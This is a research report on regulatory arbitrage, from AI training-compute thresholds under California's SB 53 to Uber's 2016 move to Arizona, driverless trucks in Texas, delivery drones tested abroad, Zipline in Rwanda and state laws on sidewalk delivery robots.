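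Other details make avoidance less likely. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. A firm that wanted only to escape the rule could have stopped just below the threshold. The post adds that the figure includes later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving those stages out. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If they do, SB 53 already covers the company, and keeping its other models small would exempt it only from the duties that apply to each model.

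Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that since June the company has recommended 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. A firm keeping its models below a threshold to avoid regulation would not normally ask legislators to lower it. The request is not conclusive evidence against such avoidance, since a lower threshold would also burden smaller rivals and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' data.

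Researchers would first need the training compute of every large model, from every developer, to separate efficiency from avoidance. If 100 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, 50 would fall below 10^26 without any avoidance. About five would fall between 0.8 and 1 times 10^26, and another five between 1 and 1.25 times 10^26. Counts of ten and zero in those bands would suggest avoidance, especially if the gap appeared only after the laws passed. Since 10^26 is also a round number, data from earlier years would be an important check.

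Outsiders cannot yet make that count because AI companies usually keep these figures secret. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. With an estimate that is off by a factor of two, outsiders cannot tell a model at 0.9 × 10^26 from one at 1.1 × 10^26.

Internal plans would be more revealing. It would be steering if managers cut a model's training budget from 1.3 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26 on legal advice, but not if they stopped at the lower figure because further training no longer improved the model. Investigators would also need to see computing outside the main training run because a developer could, for example, use a large unreleased model to write training material for a smaller one, and might argue that only the smaller model's training counts.

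Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that could help: companies would log all their computing, including the chip time, type of work, model and data for each job. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they argue that its basic form is too easy to cheat. They think further auditing could keep the error to about 6%, which would still leave some models near the line unclassified. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate computing, but broad totals would not show why a particular training run ended where it did.

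Even perfect records might not show why a developer stayed below a threshold, because the threshold can itself encourage efficiency. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model captures patterns in text before later training. If loss kept improving while compute levelled off just below 10^26, the developer would clearly have become more efficient, but the law might be one reason it tried to do so.

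A compute threshold may miss capable models whatever the developers' motives. McCandlish warned of this for a threshold of 10^26 operations, and lowering it would help only for a time. At the hypothetical rate of progress used above, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of algorithmic improvement.

### Rules and the location of deployments

No published study appears to estimate how much state or national rules change where companies deploy autonomous vehicles, drones or AI systems, so there is no effect size to compare with the 60% for mortgage lending.

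One obstacle is the small number of decisions. The mortgage economists could compare lending across many counties, but only a few companies run driverless taxis. Suppose companies have launched in ten cities, seven of them in permissive states. If a single company had put three of those seven services in strict states instead, only four of the ten would be in permissive states, so one executive's preference could reverse the finding.

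The records are also uneven, because California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their mileage, while some more permissive states require much less reporting. Data are therefore scarcest in the places where companies would deploy vehicles to avoid stricter rules. For AI software, even the location of deployment is hard to define, because one model can serve users in many countries from the same data centre.

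A useful study would follow the same companies in similar cities on either side of a state border, before and after one state changed its law. It would need data on launch dates, fleet sizes, miles driven, weather, road conditions and likely demand. It would also need to establish whether a company chose the city first and then lobbied for the law. Without such data, the evidence on location comes mainly from the histories of individual companies, including drone delivery firms that started abroad.

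## Case histories of choosing where to operate: vehicles and drones

A case history can establish the order of events and the reasons a company gave at the time, but not how common the behaviour is, because writers pick memorable cases. When Uber refused in December 2016 to apply for a permit to test self-driving cars in California, 20 other companies already held one, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Launches Self-Driving Cars on Streets of San Francisco* (2016). Uber's refusal drew far more attention than their applications did.

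### Uber leaves San Francisco

Uber began carrying customers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016 and in San Francisco on 14 December, with a trained employee in each car ready to take over. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles. Uber did not have one, and wrote in its launch announcement that it did not need one. In the same announcement, before the dispute began, Uber was already comparing places by their rules. It praised Pittsburgh, Arizona, Nevada and Florida as "pro technology" and hoped that California would take a similar view.

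California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving group, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars still needed constant monitoring and so fell outside the definition. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit, and denied that Uber was looking for a loophole. The Verge reported that in September he had told a state official by email that a permit "further reinforces the misperception that we are an AV". The email suggests that Uber wanted to avoid the autonomous-vehicle label as well as the paperwork.

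The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticised this reading in 2016 and applied the same objection to Tesla in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith 2021). California had written rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and those rules would cover nothing if a driver's presence made a car non-autonomous. Smith separates the level of automation a developer hopes to reach from the level it trusts today. Uber's cars worked like driver assistance in 2016, but Uber was testing them in order to remove the driver. Smith acknowledges a "linguistic loophole" in the statute, so Uber's reading had some support in the text but little in the purpose of the law.

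The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop, but the company refused on 16 December, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). Five days later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. It invited the company to apply for a permit, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). Uber replied that it was "looking at where we can redeploy these cars", in a statement quoted in full in Kokalitcheva's *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (2016). The cars left for Arizona by truck the next morning (Fortune, 2016).

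Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the self-driving cars, saying that "California puts the brakes on innovation and change". This Is Tucson reported that he had to defend his decision to allow the tests before Arizona had adopted rules for them.

Uber's move is strong evidence that it chose where to operate based on regulation. It moved the same cars within a day of losing their registrations, too soon for the weather, customer demand or the software to have changed. Uber could also have stayed by applying for the permit, so it had a choice between heavier and lighter rules.

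Uber already had ties to Arizona. Ducey had unveiled his 2015 executive order on self-driving cars at a joint press conference with the company, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public*. Uber also had a research partnership with the University of Arizona. It might have expanded there anyway, though perhaps later. If Uber helped shape the order, the case was partly one of regulatory entrepreneurship, in which the company helped create the permissive regime it later used.

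Uber also soon accepted the rule it had fought. In March 2017 it obtained the $150 permit and returned to California, where 26 other companies then held one (Fortune (2017)). The permit came with duties, which by 2019 included operator training, prior testing in controlled conditions, crash reports and an annual count of how often the automated system disengaged. Companies also could not charge passengers during tests. Some of these conditions may have been introduced after the 2016 dispute. Uber's return suggests that it could meet the duties and had left partly to contest the classification.

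### The crash in Tempe and Arizona's response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, reconstructed the event in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator to act. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact.

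Until autumn 2017, Uber had used two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to a single operator to run more cars. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and insufficient oversight by Arizona.

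Arizona's formal oversight was light. Under the 2015 order, the only requirement specific to the automated system was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct its movement if necessary. On 1 March 2018 Ducey added a duty to file a written statement of compliance, but only for companies testing cars with nobody inside, and the state had no process for checking the statements. Uber was exempt and filed nothing because it always had an operator on board, although the operator on the night of the crash was not watching the road.

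It is unclear whether California's rules would have prevented the death. California required a trained operator to actively monitor the car, but the NTSB does not list a second operator among the permit conditions. A permit application might have exposed the weaknesses in Uber's supervision, or an official might have approved the application. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance on testing at the time either. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state testing rules improved safety.

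Uber stopped all its road tests the day after its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 26 March 2018, Governor Doug Ducey told the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's permission to test. Arizona did not change its rules for other companies, which in November 2019 could still test as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application to test, including a plan for managing risk, and have a group of experts review it.

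Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. A company testing above 25 miles an hour needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and officials explained that the permit served as a stamp of approval. After the crash, Uber apparently valued that approval more than freedom from review. It obtained a permit and resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators per car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles an hour.

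### Driverless trucks in Texas

Uber later sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks in Texas. Unlike Uber, truck developers could not get a permit in California. The state prohibited autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on its roads until 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. Many companies based in California had to test in other states, such as Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2017. In 2025 it added a requirement that commercial driverless vehicles have state authorisation, which rests largely on the company's own statements.

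FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes California's restriction on driverless trucks partly to labour groups, which supported several bills to limit or ban the trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one of those bills.

Meanwhile, the industry grew in Texas and neighbouring states. Aurora had recorded 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 and expected its driverless fleet to exceed 200 trucks by December (Aurora, 2026). Its total had reached 440,000 miles by June, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (Transport Topics, 2026) described a planned network of ten routes, including one from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

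Some trucks described as "driverless" still had a human observer in the cab. In February 2026 Aurora was still preparing to launch its next trucks without an observer. Its competitor Kodiak planned to remove the observer from its Dallas–Houston trucks by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

Under California's new rules, a company must test heavy trucks with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate them commercially. It needs 500,000 miles of testing at each phase, ten times the requirement for light vehicles, and a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Ten trucks averaging 400 miles a day would take 125 days to complete one phase, so for a small fleet the wait may matter more than the cost of the application.

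Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August 2026, and Kodiak already had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its office in Mountain View (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks must avoid roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are taking a direct route between destinations. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued on 5 August to have the rules repealed, arguing that the DMV failed to study the economic impact properly or weigh the risk to other road users. A court could therefore close California to these trucks again.

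Within four months of the change, two companies with established operations in Texas had permits in California. That speed is good evidence that the ban had kept them out, but weaker evidence that they had been seeking lighter oversight, because a company that leaves a state where its product is illegal has no stricter review to avoid there. To test for that motive, a researcher would need to see what the companies do now that California offers a slow route to market and Texas a quick one.

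### Freight, weather and roads

Freight demand explains some of the truck companies' choices within the permissive region. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to El Paso is 600 miles long. According to Trucking Dive, Aurora said that customers find the route hard to staff and that a human driver struggles to complete it in a day. A truck that does not have to stop for a driver to rest is worth more there than on a short trip. But demand does not explain why Aurora had no trucks in California, which also has plenty of freight, including the cargo from the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, the busiest container complex in the country.

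Weather, too, explains only part of the choice of Texas. In late 2025 Aurora was still validating its trucks for driverless operation in rain and heavy wind, according to its *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A company in that position has good reason to prefer Texas to Ohio, but much less reason to prefer it to southern California, which is dry for most of the year. Texas also has difficult weather, and Aurora described one of its trucks driving through a dust storm near Midland.

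FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Kodiak's founder has talked about putting highways first. Highways are easier for a machine because they have no crosswalks and few junctions, though higher speeds and heavy loads make mistakes more serious. Road type helps explain why trucks and robotaxis developed in different settings, but it does not distinguish the two states, because California also has long interstate highways.

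These explanations show why the companies chose the southern United States and particular routes, while the ban explains why there is a gap at the California border. The effects of the ban and of these other factors may now be harder to separate, because after years in Texas the companies have depots, customers and trained staff there. They would have reason to keep most of their trucks in the state even if the rules became identical everywhere.

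### Waymo under California's permits

Waymo, a driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, is the main counterexample to the idea that strict rules drive companies away. California licensed it in steps. As of January 2019, the DMV had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver, one for testing without a driver, and none for commercial deployment. Waymo held the driverless permit but had not yet used it. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services separately from the DMV, allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

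Waymo reported that by November 2025 about 1,700 of its 2,500 robotaxis (68%) were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, even though California has some of the most demanding rules in the country. The company apparently thought rich, dense cities with many potential passengers were worth the long wait for permission.

Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for such rides throughout San Francisco. Arizona's light rules would explain why Waymo started there, but so would the suburbs' wide, dry streets, which are easier to drive on than San Francisco's hills and crowded junctions. The order of the launches is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

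Comparing Waymo with the truck companies suggests that whether a state reviews autonomous vehicles or prohibits them matters more than how strict its review is. California demanded more from Waymo than Arizona did, but it offered a series of permits that led to a commercial service. It offered truck companies no such path until 2026. The comparison is imperfect because carrying passengers and hauling freight are different businesses, and because Waymo had the backing of Google's parent company and could afford to wait.

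### Delivery drones go abroad

Drone companies chose between countries as well as states. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, introduced general rules for small commercial drones in August 2016. Those rules, called Part 107, require the pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. Companies can apply for waivers, but the FAA will not waive this requirement for flights that carry other people's goods for payment.

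The rule that a pilot must keep the drone in sight makes most delivery uneconomic. If a pilot can see a small drone from half a mile away, each pilot could serve less than one square mile, while a drone that can fly 50 miles out and return could serve almost 8,000. To use that range for paid deliveries, a company needed an air carrier certificate under rules written for small charter airlines.

Amazon complained mainly about delay. In December 2014, before Part 107 existed, its vice-president Paul Misener wrote to warn the FAA that Amazon would move more of its drone research abroad unless it soon got permission to test outdoors. In March 2015 Misener told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken so long to approve one drone that the model had become obsolete. He added that no other country had made Amazon wait more than one or two months to begin testing. The Guardian reported the same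 month that Amazon was flying drones at a site in British Columbia, close to the US border.

Amazon followed through on its warning and spent money on testing abroad. Canada's quicker permission is the most plausible reason for its choice of site, because weather and terrain hardly change within a few hundred metres of a border, and Amazon had no Canadian delivery customers there.

In Britain, Amazon worked openly with the aviation regulator. In July 2016 the British government agreed to trials of flights beyond the operator's sight, of obstacle avoidance, and of one person supervising several drones. The regulator expected the results to inform its future policy. Amazon made its first delivery to a British customer near Cambridge that December. Amazon got permission more quickly in Britain, but the trials were still supervised and the country's aviation regulator was strict.

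Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent, followed a similar course in Australia. The BBC reported that Google tested early versions of the drones in Queensland in 2014 and cited the country's "progressive" drone rules as a reason. Wing later delivered food and medicines to homes around Canberra, where some residents complained about the noise. Australia's aviation regulator approved a regular service there in April 2019. Local need doesn't explain this choice well, because Canberra has good roads and plenty of shops, and many American suburbs would have offered similar customers.

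### Blood delivery in Rwanda

Medical need explains Zipline's choice of Rwanda much better than regulatory arbitrage does. The Californian company began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, using drones that fly a planned route without a pilot steering them and drop packages by parachute. Rwanda is hilly, and many of its rural hospitals are far from the central blood stores. Blood products spoil quickly, and doctors cannot easily predict which type they will need, so hospitals either waste blood by stocking everything or risk running out in an emergency by stocking little.

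Zipline's chief executive, Keller Rinaudo, emphasised the government's readiness to act as well as the need. In a 2017 TED talk he argued that small, agile developing economies could out-innovate large, rich ones. This leaves the motive mixed, since a government that decides quickly can attract a company through either lighter review or a prompt contract. Rwanda also paid Zipline for its service, whereas Canada and Britain did not pay Amazon.

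In a 2022 study in The Lancet Global Health, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues measured the time saved on 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered between March 2017 and December 2019, 43% of which were emergencies. The average delivery took 49.6 minutes, which was 79 minutes faster than estimated driving times and 98 minutes faster than road deliveries in government records. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the hospital's distance and the quality of the roads.

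The researchers also looked at blood that expired unused. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. After drone delivery began, 7.1 fewer units expired each month, a reduction of 67% at twelve months.

The study measured time and waste, not patients' survival, so it does not show how many lives the service saved. Other improvements in Rwanda's blood system during the same years could also explain part of the fall in waste. But the drones saved well over an hour on an average delivery, enough to give a health ministry a reason to buy the service regardless of US aviation rules. They would have saved much less time for an American city hospital with its own blood bank.

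Critics object that companies and aid agencies use poorer countries to test technology that is not ready for use at home. *Do no harm* (2017), by Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald, makes the general argument and includes cargo drones among its examples. It distinguishes managing a risk that people already face from introducing a new one, and argues that humanitarian projects often lack the safeguards that other fields require for experiments. Some doctors also questioned the need for Zipline's drone deliveries. When Ghana prepared to hire the company in 2018, the Ghana Medical Association objected that the service did not fit the country's primary healthcare policy.

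Zipline's defenders reply that Rwanda's government chose, paid for and later expanded the service, and that Rwandan patients benefited. The measured savings support this reply but do not fully answer the critics, because a useful service can still expose people on the ground to risks they had no say in. Companies also tested in Canada, Britain and Australia, which are rich countries. Amazon and Wing were evidently looking for quick approval, whether the country was rich or poor.

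### The return to the United States

In April 2019 Wing became the first drone company to receive an air carrier certificate from the FAA, its home regulator, and it attributed the approval partly to thousands of safe flights in Australia. Amazon received its certificate in August 2020 and Zipline in June 2022. In September 2023 the FAA allowed Zipline to fly beyond the pilot's sight without observers on the ground watching for other aircraft. In May 2024 it gave Amazon permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

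These approvals came one company at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, called Part 108. An executive order in June had set a target of finishing the rule within 240 days. Under the proposal, operators would need a permit for smaller operations or a certificate, with more FAA oversight, for larger ones. A delivery company could operate under a permit with up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted technical standards, instead of having the FAA certify each design as it usually does.

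If those terms became law, companies could bunch just below the limit of 100 drones. A company with 98 might delay buying more or divide its business between two operators. More importantly, a general rule would weaken the reason for testing abroad, since companies could plan around published conditions instead of negotiating their own exemptions.

Whether these companies went abroad to avoid oversight or to gather evidence for it depends on what they did with the results. Wing used its foreign flights to support its application to the FAA, a stricter regulator. The FAA had reason to ask for that evidence, and Wing could hardly have produced it at home without permission to fly there. Still, the delay benefited Wing's American neighbours more than its Australian ones, who lived with the early noise and risk. Amazon's record is less clear. It cooperated with the British regulator, but its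 regular American deliveries did not begin until late 2022, six years after its first delivery near Cambridge.

Uber's move to Arizona fits the evidence-gathering account poorly. California would have required Uber to report crashes and disengagements and Arizona did not, so the move reduced what any regulator could learn from the tests. Uber gathered driving data for its own engineers and returned to California within three months, but it had left to avoid a permit that many of its competitors already held. Arizona also had no process for judging whether a single operator, who might become distracted, was enough.

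## Legislative records: sidewalk delivery robots

Makers of sidewalk delivery robots have tended to ask state legislators for a law, and have seldom moved their machines to a friendlier state as Uber did. At least 23 states had laws on these robots by the end of 2022, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, and all of them began as bills introduced in 2017 or later. The bills, amendments and committee records show both what companies asked for and what they got.

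### Neither pedestrian nor motor vehicle

Serve Robotics, which began as a project at the delivery company Postmates, runs more than 2,000 sidewalk robots. According to its March 2026 annual report (*Form 10-K*), each robot leaves a depot in the morning, drives to a restaurant and waits outside while staff load it. It takes the food to the customer, who comes to the kerb and unlocks the lid with an app. Remote supervisors watch the fleet over a video link and help at road crossings or when a robot gets stuck. Serve rates its robots at Level 4 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, which means nobody has to watch them while they stay within set conditions, so one supervisor can look after several deliveries at once.

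Kentucky's traffic code defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot or in a wheelchair", which excludes robots. It defines anything that carries people or property over public highways as a vehicle, and treats every vehicle as a motor vehicle unless it is on a list of exceptions that includes farm tractors, road rollers and electric scooters. A delivery robot on a Kentucky road could therefore count as a motor vehicle and fall under rules written for cars.

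The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026), a bill drafted in February, would add the robots to that list of exceptions. "Personal delivery device" is the usual name for them in US state law. Under the bill, a robot would have the rights and duties of a pedestrian or cyclist, except for duties that could not apply to a machine or would place an "unreasonable burden" on its operation. The bill does not define an unreasonable burden, so the second exception could be broad.

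The bill also has a weak human-in-the-loop requirement. A person acting for the company must be "capable of monitoring and exercising control" over the robot, but nobody has to be watching it. Companies need that flexibility because a robot that occupied one supervisor for the whole trip would save little labour compared with a bicycle courier.

The companies may not have needed these laws. Serve told investors that delivery robots may generally use most American sidewalks "by default". The delivery company DoorDash told New Mexico lawmakers that it did not technically need a state law to launch there, according to KANW's *Delivery company DoorDash wants to roll out robots on New Mexico roads* (2026). If both are right, a company that wanted to avoid robot-specific rules could have started in a state that had none. But a statute removes the risk that a police officer or court will treat a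 robot as an unregistered car, and it can stop cities from banning the robots.

### Limits that followed the machine

Virginia passed the first state law on sidewalk delivery robots in 2017. It covered robots that weighed less than 50 pounds without cargo and travelled at no more than 10 miles an hour, and it let local governments ban them. Starship Technologies, whose six-wheeled robot holds about 20 pounds of goods, worked with lawmakers on that bill and on others in Idaho and Wisconsin. Later laws in some states allowed much heavier machines.

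| State law | Maximum weight (pounds) | Maximum speed on sidewalks (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (2017) | 50 | 10 |
| Idaho | 80 | 10 |
| Wisconsin | 80 | 10 |
| New Hampshire | 80 | 10 |
| Washington | 120 | 6 |
| Georgia | 500 | 4 |
| Pennsylvania | 550 | 12 |

Carl Hansen, who handles government relations for the robot company Coco, told Smart Cities Dive that the differences often depend on which company led the push for a law. He said Starship's bills of 2017 and 2018 suited its own robot. Amazon and FedEx then sought laws in 2019 and 2020 for robots with other uses. FedEx's Roxo could carry 100 pounds, five times as much as Starship's robot. Hansen worked for a competitor that had to operate under the older laws, so he had some reason to describe them as tailored to Starship. But the figures are consistent with his account. Idaho and Wisconsin, where Starship helped with the legislation,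 have low limits, and Pennsylvania, which legislated in 2020, has the highest in the table.

Rising limits could also mean that legislators had grown more comfortable with the robots. Companies did not get everything they wanted. Georgia's speed limit of 4 miles an hour is a brisk walking pace, and a company with a 500-pound robot seems unlikely to have asked for it. Starship's chief executive, Alastair Westgarth, said that some bills meant to make the robots safe would have hindered its service.

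FedEx has since cancelled Roxo, but a new kind of robot is now designed around weight limits of around 500 pounds. In September 2025, DoorDash introduced Dot, a robot for bike lanes, roads, sidewalks and driveways. Dot weighs 350 pounds, carries up to 30 pounds of cargo and can reach 20 miles an hour. Kinetic energy rises in proportion to weight and to the square of speed, so an empty Dot at full speed has 28 times the energy of a 50-pound robot at 10 miles an hour. State laws may put both robots in the same category.

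This expansion of the category is the strongest sign of arbitrage in the legislative record. Under the Kentucky bill, a 500-pound robot could travel along the side of a road at 20 miles an hour without counting as a motor vehicle. Kentucky already requires owners to register "low-speed vehicles", which have four wheels and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Low-speed vehicles are usually much heavier than Dot and carry people, so legislators have reasons to treat the two differently. But it was easier to justify treating robots like pedestrians when they weighed less than 50 pounds and stayed on the sidewalk.

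In slides prepared for Kentucky lawmakers in August 2026, DoorDash wrote that it had "passed legislation" that year in Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee to allow Dot. The company may have exaggerated its influence over those legislatures, since it was trying to win support in a fourth state. But the Louisiana law does suit Dot. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026) requires a robot to weigh less than 500 pounds without cargo and travel at no more than 20 miles an hour, which is Dot's top speed. The law also lets robots use the edges of roads with speed limits of up to 55 miles an hour, up from 35, and no longer requires them to display lights at night.

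### Whether early rules keep rivals out

A company that writes its own robot's weight into law may also shut out heavier competitors. Serve is the clearest example of such a competitor. It told investors that Washington state's 120-pound limit would have to change before it could expand there. Serve evidently expects to change the law rather than its robot, whereas DJI made a lighter drone for Japan. Serve may be less willing to redesign because it built its latest robot to carry more and travel further, and a lighter version for one state would lose part of that advantage.

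A low limit may be meant to reassure legislators rather than to keep rivals out. Starship could truthfully tell legislators in 2017 that its robot was light and slow, and writing those qualities into the bill would have reassured them. The bill's text would be the same either way. Internal documents might distinguish the two motives, as would a record of Starship opposing later increases to the limit.

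The early barriers also proved fairly weak. Virginia has since raised its weight limit from 50 pounds to 500. In August 2026, Fast Casual's *Wonder, Serve Robotics partner to expand autonomous delivery on Grubhub* reported that Serve's robots were coming to Alexandria, where the state's original law would have excluded them.

Washington, D.C., was also reconsidering its weight limit. In May 2026, councilmember Charles Allen proposed an emergency measure, the Council of the District of Columbia's *Personal Delivery Device Weight Limit Temporary Amendment Act of 2026* (2026). It would allow robots weighing up to 250 pounds without cargo and let the city's transport department set a higher limit without another vote. The bill names no company. By August, Coco's robots were delivering food and groceries in the city, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E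 like robot* (2026). The timing suggests a connection but does not establish that Coco asked for the change or needed it.

Differences between state laws may hamper small companies more than any single limit does. Ritukar Vijay, who runs the robot company Ottonomy, told Smart Cities Dive that getting every state to agree would be "a nightmare". A large company can pay for that work. DoorDash sent four employees to one committee meeting, including its head of public policy for the western states and a specialist in autonomous systems policy, according to the agenda published by the New Mexico Legislature (2026).

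### DoorDash's model law and the power of cities

At a meeting on 14 July 2026, DoorDash gave New Mexico legislators a model law for delivery robots. It would allow robots of up to 500 pounds including cargo, limit them to 10 miles an hour near pedestrians, and require $100,000 of insurance per robot (Montaño, 2026, *DoorDash is laying the groundwork to bring autonomous deliveries to NM*). DoorDash did not say when or where it would launch. Seeking the law before committing to the market is close to regulatory entrepreneurship, except that DoorDash said its business did not depend on the change.

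The most disputed clause concerned preemption of local law. DoorDash wanted the state to bar local governments from imposing taxes, fees or rules on the robots, except in the interest of public safety. State senator Linda Trujillo called this a "huge red flag" and predicted that groups representing cities would fight it. Kierra Phifer of DoorDash replied that the company did not mean to "sidestep" local governments and wanted the authority to begin conversations with them. The reply is not very persuasive, because DoorDash could talk to cities without a state law limiting their powers.

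Without preemption, a robot that crosses from one suburb to the next in ten minutes could face two sets of speed limits and fees. But cities maintain the sidewalks, receive the complaints, and know which streets are too narrow or crowded. A public safety exception might cover those streets, but a city would probably have to defend each rule as a safety measure, which might be difficult for a simple limit on the number of robots.

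The Kentucky bill would go further than DoorDash's proposal in New Mexico, because it bars every local tax, fee and requirement, with no exception for safety. Louisiana used to let local governments ban the robots in the interest of public safety. Since 29 May 2026, local governments there may only regulate the robots, and only in ways consistent with state law, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026).

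Tennessee's original bill would have removed local governments' power to ban the robots, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 1684* (2026). On 9 February the state senate amended it to keep that power and add a power to regulate. The senate also barred the robots from bike lanes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, according to LegiList's *SB 1625* (2026). The final act kept the local powers, according to a summary by CTAS (2026), an advisory service for the state's county governments. DoorDash still listed Tennessee among its successes, apparently because it valued permission to use bike lanes and road edges even if a city could later withdraw it.

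### The Kansas veto

Kansas legislators passed a bill on sidewalk robots in 2022, but Governor Laura Kelly vetoed it. Kelly said the bill left safety questions open, including the minimum liability provisions and who would enforce the rules. The bill had also raised concerns about couriers' jobs. No legislator moved to reconsider it after the veto.

Kelly's veto did not ban the robots. If Serve is right about the default position, the veto left Kansas with no special rules for them. Companies kept seeking laws in other states, so they seem to have preferred a favourable statute to none.

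"Lighter oversight" is therefore an awkward description of what these companies sought. Kentucky's bill would require a company to carry insurance, put an identifying number and contact details on each robot, and fit brakes and night lights. These duties would be an addition if no law already covered the robots, but the bill would be a large exemption if motor vehicle law applied. The companies say the robots were already legal. If so, they accepted some regulation in return for certainty. Otherwise, they obtained permission for something that existing law might not have allowed.

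The record supports the view that robot companies often helped write the rules instead of looking for places without any. It is weaker evidence of how much their help mattered. A bill's text rarely shows who drafted it, and reporters can more easily learn that a company met with legislators than which clauses it supplied. New Mexico is an unusually clear case because DoorDash presented its own model.

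### Where the robots operate

Serve Robotics' presence in cities that demand permits is some evidence that makers do not choose places mainly for light rules. Its sidewalk robots operate in Chicago and Los Angeles, where they still run under pilot programmes at the discretion of each city's transport department. *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) reports that the company had about 2,050 robots at the end of March 2026 and operated in 44 cities across 14 states. The city and state counts may include hospital deployments, because Serve had bought a maker of indoor hospital robots in January.

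Serve expanded further in Chicago in December 2026, when it began serving three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Coco also operates in the city. Illinois has a strict biometric data law, and in October two customers filed proposed class actions accusing the companies of scanning faces and hands without consent, according to Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face*. The plaintiffs seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Both companies deny the claims and maintain that they collect no biometric data, so their presence in Illinois may mean only that they expected the law not to affect them.

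Demand is the most likely reason for choosing Chicago and Los Angeles. A robot earns money only when restaurants and customers are close together, and both cities have many neighbourhoods like that. Serve also needs to grow quickly because it lost $101.4 million in 2025 on revenue of $2.7 million. Permits do not seem to cost it much, since it told investors that complying with laws and regulations had not materially affected its spending or results.

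Serve reported in its annual report that state laws have been "largely industry-friendly". It named only Washington state, New York state and the city of Santa Monica as places where the law would have to change before it could enter. New York and Santa Monica prohibit autonomous devices on sidewalks. As with Waymo and the driverless trucks in California, prohibitions seem to matter more than permits. The report is fairly good evidence of these legal barriers, because investors can sue over false statements. It is less useful for ranking the company's motives, since lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

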